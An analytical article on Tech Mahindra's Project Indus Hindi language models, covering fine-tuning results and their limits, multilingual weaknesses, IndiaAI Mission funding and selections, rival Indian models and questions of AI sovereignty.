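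Malhotra and colleagues argue that the number of active parameters can matter more than the total when a system serves many students. This holds for computing, because each token should take less than half the work that the 8-billion-parameter model needs. But the machine still has to store all 30 billion parameters, which would take up 60 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, or 15 if compressed to four bits. The design suits a data centre that serves thousands of schools much better than a single computer in one school.

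The team fine-tuned the model on questions that followed the curriculum of NCERT, India's national school curriculum body, in physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology. A pilot on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer, passed through 1,000 examples three times in 39 minutes. The full run then used 112,000 educational records on an NVIDIA H200 processor:

| | Pilot | Full run |
|---|---|---|
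| Examples | 1,000 | 112,000 |
| Tokens processed | Not given | 57.88 million |
| Time | 39 minutes | 12 hours 52 minutes |
| Token accuracy | 98.92% | 87.61% |
| Perplexity | Not given | About 1.63 |

Token accuracy is the share of tokens in a reference text that the model predicts correctly. At each position, the software gives the model the true text so far and checks whether its first choice for the next token matches the real one. Perplexity also takes account of how confident the model was. If p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then:

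perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perfect perplexity score is 1. A score of 1.63 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 61 per cent (1 ÷ 1.63).

These are respectable results for prediction, but they do not measure teaching. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as punctuation, word endings and the stock phrases of a worked solution. If the run used each record once, the records average about 517 tokens, and 87.61 per cent accuracy would leave about 64 mismatches in each. Most could be harmless differences in wording, but one could be the wrong acceleration in a physics problem, and both count equally in the score. A correct explanation worded differently from the reference would score badly.

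The software also corrects the model after every token, so a mistake in the second line of a calculation doesn't carry into later lines as it would for a tutor. The pilot's higher score isn't evidence of better teaching either, because the model saw the same 1,000 examples three times and may largely have memorised them.

The team also assessed fuller answers, using criteria that included correctness, fit with the curriculum, and whether the model kept to the right language and script. Malhotra and colleagues report strong reasoning in all four subjects and say that fine-tuning improved formulas, calculations and step-by-step solutions. But they publish no scores for these criteria, no results from before fine-tuning, and no comparison with either earlier Indus model or the education model. Their claim of strong reasoning is plausible, since NVIDIA's model was already capable, but readers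 can't verify it without the scores.

### Right physics, wrong language

The model's reasoning was more reliable than its language. It did best in English and Hindi, and its results were encouraging but uneven in Sanskrit, Nepali and Maithili, which share the Devanagari script with Hindi. In languages with less training text or other scripts, it sometimes switched to a neighbouring language, mixed two languages or inserted characters from the wrong script. Malhotra and colleagues attribute most of the trouble in these languages to inconsistent language rather than wrong facts. However, they also say that fine-tuning improved factual accuracy in Dogri and Kashmiri, so some of the facts must have been wrong before.

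This is a serious weakness for Project Indus. A student who asks about Newton's laws in Maithili and gets a correct answer in Hindi gains little from a model meant to support Maithili. A shared script may hide the problem, because a check for wrong characters will not detect when the model switches from one Devanagari language to another.

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that better data, a tokenizer that covers more languages and training for each language may help more than a larger model. The advice is sensible, but they did not compare models of different sizes, so their evaluation does not show that size matters less. It does show that Tech Mahindra could contribute most through the dialect text and speech that Makers Lab has spent years collecting and few others have. NVIDIA can supply the physics.

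### Building or adapting

Malhotra used to present Indus's independence from other companies' models as its main distinction, and in Tech Mahindra's launch announcement he called Indus a "seminal effort" for that reason. By 2026 he and his colleagues described the strategy behind Indus as combining open models, adaptation to particular subjects, synthetic data and evaluation.

The team had good reasons to build the first model from scratch. They could choose all the training text and design a tokenizer around Hindi, which is much harder to change in a finished model. They also did not depend on another company's choices about what to leave out. Joshi's point about learning is convincing, because people who have cleaned a corpus and run a training job themselves are better placed to find out why someone else's model fails in Dogri. Soneja's argument about credibility also depends on the company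 having built at least one model of its own.

The case for adapting an open model is that it produces a better model for far less money. At $4 an hour, the computing time for the full run on the H200 would have cost about $50, although preparing the records would have cost much more. Tech Mahindra says the adapted model can reason through school physics, while the model it built from scratch did no better than guessing on harder science questions in Hindi. A company also has a fair amount of control over an open model, because it can keep its own copy and continue to change it.

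For a school product, adapting an existing model is the better choice, because the money needed to pretrain another small one could instead pay Maithili teachers to write and check examples. The team could also go beyond fine-tuning and continue pretraining an open model on dialect text, much as NVIDIA did with Hindi. The main weakness of the new approach is how Tech Mahindra describes it. "Built from scratch" was largely true of Indus 1.2B, but the company should not use the phrase for models that start with someone else's parameters.

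### Customers and recent news

There is still little evidence that the Indus models have customers. Joshi said in July 2024 that the company was discussing commercial arrangements with clients and within the Mahindra group. In February 2025 Intel reported that group companies such as Mahindra Finance were looking at possible uses. The later announcements mention industries and classrooms but do not name any bank, hospital or school that has adopted an Indus model.

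On the July 2026 earnings call, Joshi said that Makers Lab still played "a central role" in applied AI research, and Soneja said the company was investing in sovereign and industry-specific models. Neither mentioned Indus in his prepared remarks, according to the transcript from Tech Mahindra (2026). Both spent much more time on Orion, the company's platform for building and running AI agents, which already had clients.

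In September 2026 Tech Mahindra announced a partnership with CoRover.ai to offer Indian-made AI abroad, according to a Reuters brief on Zerodha's *Tech Mahindra* page. CoRover makes BharatGPT, the only other Indian project that Malhotra credited in 2024 with building from the ground up. CoRover also has the kind of customer that Indus lacks. Puri reported in February that its customer service system for Indian Railways' ticketing company handled more than 5,000 bookings a day. The brief lists sovereign AI and digital public infrastructure among the partnership's aims but does not mention Indus.

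## Project Indus in India's sovereign AI programme

While looking for customers, Tech Mahindra also won a place in the Indian government's AI programme. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is 10 million). PMIndia, the prime minister's official website, lists "the tech sovereignty of India" among the mission's aims. People disagree about how much of the model, data and hardware has to be domestic for AI to count as sovereign.

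### How the Mission supports model builders

The Mission's Innovation Centre, which funds the models, has Rs 1,971.37 crore, or 19 per cent of the budget, according to a Mint article on Magzter. Most of the support is computing time. Veda.ng, an independent analysis site, explained in August 2026 that the government approves private cloud companies, directs users to them and pays part of the bill. Outlook Business reported in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* that the subsidy covers the full cost of training a foundation model but only 40 per cent of other work, such as running a finished model. Teams can also get help with other research expenses, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). They keep the intellectual property in what they build.

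In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau put the government's "financial and compute support" for Sarvam AI at Rs 246.72 crore, which seems to be mostly the value of computing time rather than a cash grant. Outlook Business had given almost exactly that figure as the total cost of Sarvam's project, which used 4,096 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, and put the subsidy at Rs 98.68 crore. According to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites, the Mission's office had received only Rs 401 crore for all its work by 9 February 2026, less than half of what the government had by then promised to a single team.

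### The selection of September 2025

On 18 September 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced eight more model builders, including Tech Mahindra. They joined Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI, which the government had chosen earlier that year. The government had received more than 500 proposals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*.

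*MeitY unveils the logo and key flagship initiatives* lists two tasks for Makers Lab: an "efficient 8B parameter model" for Indian languages, with a focus on Hindi dialects, and Orion, its agent platform, for use in government. In its results release a month later, Tech Mahindra (2025) presented Orion as a product for global enterprises and did not mention a government version.

Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) put Tech Mahindra's allocation at Rs 1.06 crore, or about $120,000. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, got Rs 988.6 crore, about 930 times as much. Fractal Analytics got Rs 34.58 crore for a reasoning model of up to 70 billion parameters. Daily Excelsior's *India’s Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that BharatGen announced its own figure, but no government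 document appears to confirm Tech Mahindra's.

It is also unclear what the Rs 1.06 crore covers. *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that BharatGen said it would spend most of its money on processors and other computing, and less than a quarter on staff, data and overheads. Tech Mahindra may spend its allocation in a similar way.

Although small, Rs 1.06 crore could pay for a lot of training. In the government's 2025 tender, the lowest bid for an H100 was Rs 134 an hour on a monthly contract, so Rs 1.06 crore would rent one for about 79,000 hours. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, 79,000 hours would be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly 90 times as many as Makers Lab had for Indus 1.2B. If Tech Mahindra did not pretrain the education model itself, a shortage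 of text is a better explanation than a shortage of government money.

The money can hardly have mattered to a company with revenue of Rs 13,995 crore that quarter, but the recognition did, and Joshi told investors the company was honoured. In January 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited all 12 teams to his residence. PMIndia described the teams as "Indian AI Start-Ups", although Tech Mahindra had more than 150,000 employees.

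### Eight billion parameters or one trillion?

According to AlphaStreet, Joshi said on the October 2025 earnings call that, as part of the Mission, "we are partnering to develop" a sovereign language model with 1 trillion parameters. Open Source For You's headline, *Tech Mahindra Builds 1-Trillion-Parameter Sovereign LLM*, credits the model to Tech Mahindra alone.

The correct figure for Tech Mahindra's own model is 8 billion parameters. The ministry gave that number in September, and Tech Mahindra called the size "a deliberate design decision" on its page for the February 2026 summit. The company's written results, published on the day of Joshi's call, mention the Mission but no trillion-parameter model. The Hans India's *India Selects 8 Organisations, Including IIT Bombay, to Build Trillion-Parameter AI Model* reported that the trillion-parameter task belonged to BharatGen.

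The budget is also too small for the larger figure of 1 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter and the same processor price and speed, pretraining a model of that size would cost about Rs 1,360 crore, roughly 1,300 times Tech Mahindra's allocation of Rs 1.06 crore. A mixture-of-experts design would cost much less, but still many times the allocation.

Joshi may have meant that Tech Mahindra was a partner in a national programme whose largest model would reach 1 trillion parameters. A direct partnership with BharatGen is also possible, but the leading members Agarwal lists are all universities and research institutes.

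### Other Indian models

Several of the other teams have released more than Tech Mahindra has. The government launched Chariot-1, the newest of the models below, on 26 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, is one of the first four teams, presumably under a new name.

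| Model | Parameters | Languages | Openness | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indus 1.2B | 1.2 billion | Hindi and, by the company's count, 37+ dialects | Downloadable | No named customer |
| Tech Mahindra's education model | 8 billion | Mainly Hindi | No public download | Intended for schools |
| Sarvam AI's models | 30 and 105 billion | Indian languages | The government commissioned an open-source model | Sarvam is supplying an AI workspace to Maharashtra |
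| BharatGen's Param-1 | 2.9 billion | English and Hindi | Downloadable | Intended as a base for other developers |
| Chariot-1 | Three sizes, not disclosed | Speech in English and 10 Indian languages | Its text-encoding method is open source | None reported yet |

Sarvam's workspace is also called Indus but is unrelated to Tech Mahindra's project. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* reported in August 2026 that Maharashtra had approved the workspace for about 2,500 officials, who will use it to draft notes, translate documents and search scanned records in 22 languages. Sarvam says the data will stay in India and the state will be able to inspect the systems. Tech Mahindra has no comparable government customer.

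In July 2026 Vaishnaw told the lower house of Parliament that the Mission was supporting 20 models, 12 large and 8 small. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that five were already public. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the minister named Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Avataar AI, but not Tech Mahindra. He also mentioned unnamed small models for language technologies and AI agents, which may include Tech Mahindra's work. A second reply in August, covered in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), listed "Indus" among the products already launched, but this was Sarvam's product of the same name.

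In November an official told Business Standard that Tech Mahindra was one of five companies still working to release models over the next 12 to 15 months (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026), although Tech Mahindra had announced the launch of its education model nine months earlier. The official may have meant further releases, since the list includes Gnani, which had already launched one model. But the statement is also consistent with the lack of any public download from Tech Mahindra.

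ZenteiQ is the fairest comparison, because the government selected it in the same round and it also builds small models. Its Dhīr models, with 2 and 5 billion parameters, came out in November 2026 and can run offline on a phone. Malhotra had wanted Indus to do much the same.

Other teams are starting to cover the languages Tech Mahindra works on. According to IANS, Soket's EKA-1 covers all 22 languages in the constitution's Eighth Schedule, including Maithili and Dogri. If EKA-1 handles them well, Project Indus will be most distinctive in varieties outside the schedule, such as Bhojpuri, Magahi and Braj Bhasha.

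Chariot's encoding method, IndicShift, could be useful there. It maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so a model can learn from similar words in different scripts. The team reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than with OpenAI's tokenizer, and results 5 to 8 per cent better for the same computing power. Hindi and Bhojpuri already share a script, so IndicShift would not help a model connect them, but a model might learn some Maithili from Bengali. Makers Lab would probably have to pretrain its model again to benefit.

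### Should India build its own models?

In *Breaking myths about India's AI capabilities*, the technology entrepreneur and writer Vivek Wadhwa (2025) used Project Indus as proof that India can build a large language model. He argued against Altman and two co-founders of Infosys, Nandan Nilekani and N. R. Narayana Murthy. According to Wadhwa, Nilekani wanted India to concentrate on simpler projects such as computing infrastructure and cloud services, while Murthy doubted that the country could yet build a large language model, because it lacked large databases and a structured approach to solving problems. Wadhwa replied by repeating Gurnani's claims about the low cost and wide language coverage of Indus, and likened the project to India's low-cost Mars mission.

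Comparing Indus to India's Mars mission is too generous, because the spacecraft reached Mars while Indus 1.2B scored poorly even in Hindi. Makers Lab did pretrain a model cheaply, but it struggled to find enough text, which supports Murthy's point about data. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is much better evidence for Wadhwa's conclusion.

Neither model resolves Nilekani's objection, which was about priorities. Even if India can build language models, it may get more from spending the money on computing infrastructure.

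Vaishnaw's argument suits Project Indus better. When he announced the selection, he said that India would need large models but also "a thousand smaller models to solve specific problems", and that sector-specific models would be more effective and more in demand. The budget seems to favour large models, since BharatGen received about two-thirds of the Rs 1,500 crore in that round. But large models cost far more to train, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the government thinks little of small ones.

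But a small, specialised model can be built on a foreign one, as Tech Mahindra's turn to NVIDIA's models shows. India could therefore accept Vaishnaw's argument and build its own models for schools and farms without training the base models itself.

In Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), Sarvam's co-founder said India must invest in its own models, computing and talent to depend less on foreign platforms. Raghavan had an obvious interest in making this argument, since HCLTech, a rival of Tech Mahindra, had just led a $300 million investment in Sarvam. His concern is still reasonable, because a foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a service. It is weaker for foreign models that Indian companies have already downloaded, since they can keep running their copies.

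### How sovereign is Project Indus?

Tech Mahindra calls both the original Indus and the education model sovereign. The original has the better claim, mainly because Makers Lab trained all its parameters in India. Any Indian company or government department can also run the copy on Hugging Face without asking Tech Mahindra. The parameters of the education model are not public, so the company controls it. The Mission's terms, which leave intellectual property with the developer, don't give the state control either.

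The base model is the weakest part of the education model's claim to be sovereign. Puri's description points to NVIDIA's Nemotron. Particle News' *Tech Mahindra and NVIDIA launch Hindi first education LLM under Project Indus* mentions a report that the base was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which neither company has confirmed. Both could be right, since NVIDIA has published an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model that it made from that Llama model. Either way, the base would be American, and Tech Mahindra would depend on NVIDIA or Meta for a better one. Tech Mahindra's announcement nevertheless presented Nemotron as a way to speed up "sovereign model development".

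The data for Indus 1.2B were mostly under Indian control, but some of the content was foreign. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, argue that models trained on translations of English text, mostly from urban settings, miss cultural differences in India. Makers Lab's translation of part of the Pile has this problem. Madva and colleagues also point out that training text usually comes from the formal variety of a language, which can differ greatly from everyday speech. The village samples are therefore the most valuable Indian data in the project, and the education model's synthetic text is a poor substitute for them.

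Both models depend on foreign chips. Makers Lab used NVIDIA processors to train Indus 1.2B and again for the later education work. Sarvam also depends on NVIDIA, so if a sovereign model had to use only Indian hardware, the leading Indian models would not qualify either. The original Indus can, however, run on ordinary Intel processors, which are easier to obtain than advanced graphics processors.

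Project Indus meets the funding test for sovereignty most easily. An Indian company paid for most of the work, and the Indian government has reportedly allocated a little more, though Intel's engineers also helped and NVIDIA provided free models and early access.

These distinctions may soon affect sales. Officials told Business Standard that the government might ask critical departments, such as defence, to avoid advanced models from non-Indian companies altogether. The government would then have to decide whether an Indian company's adaptation of an American model counts as Indian. If it does not count, Tech Mahindra could offer only Indus 1.2B, which is too weak for such work.
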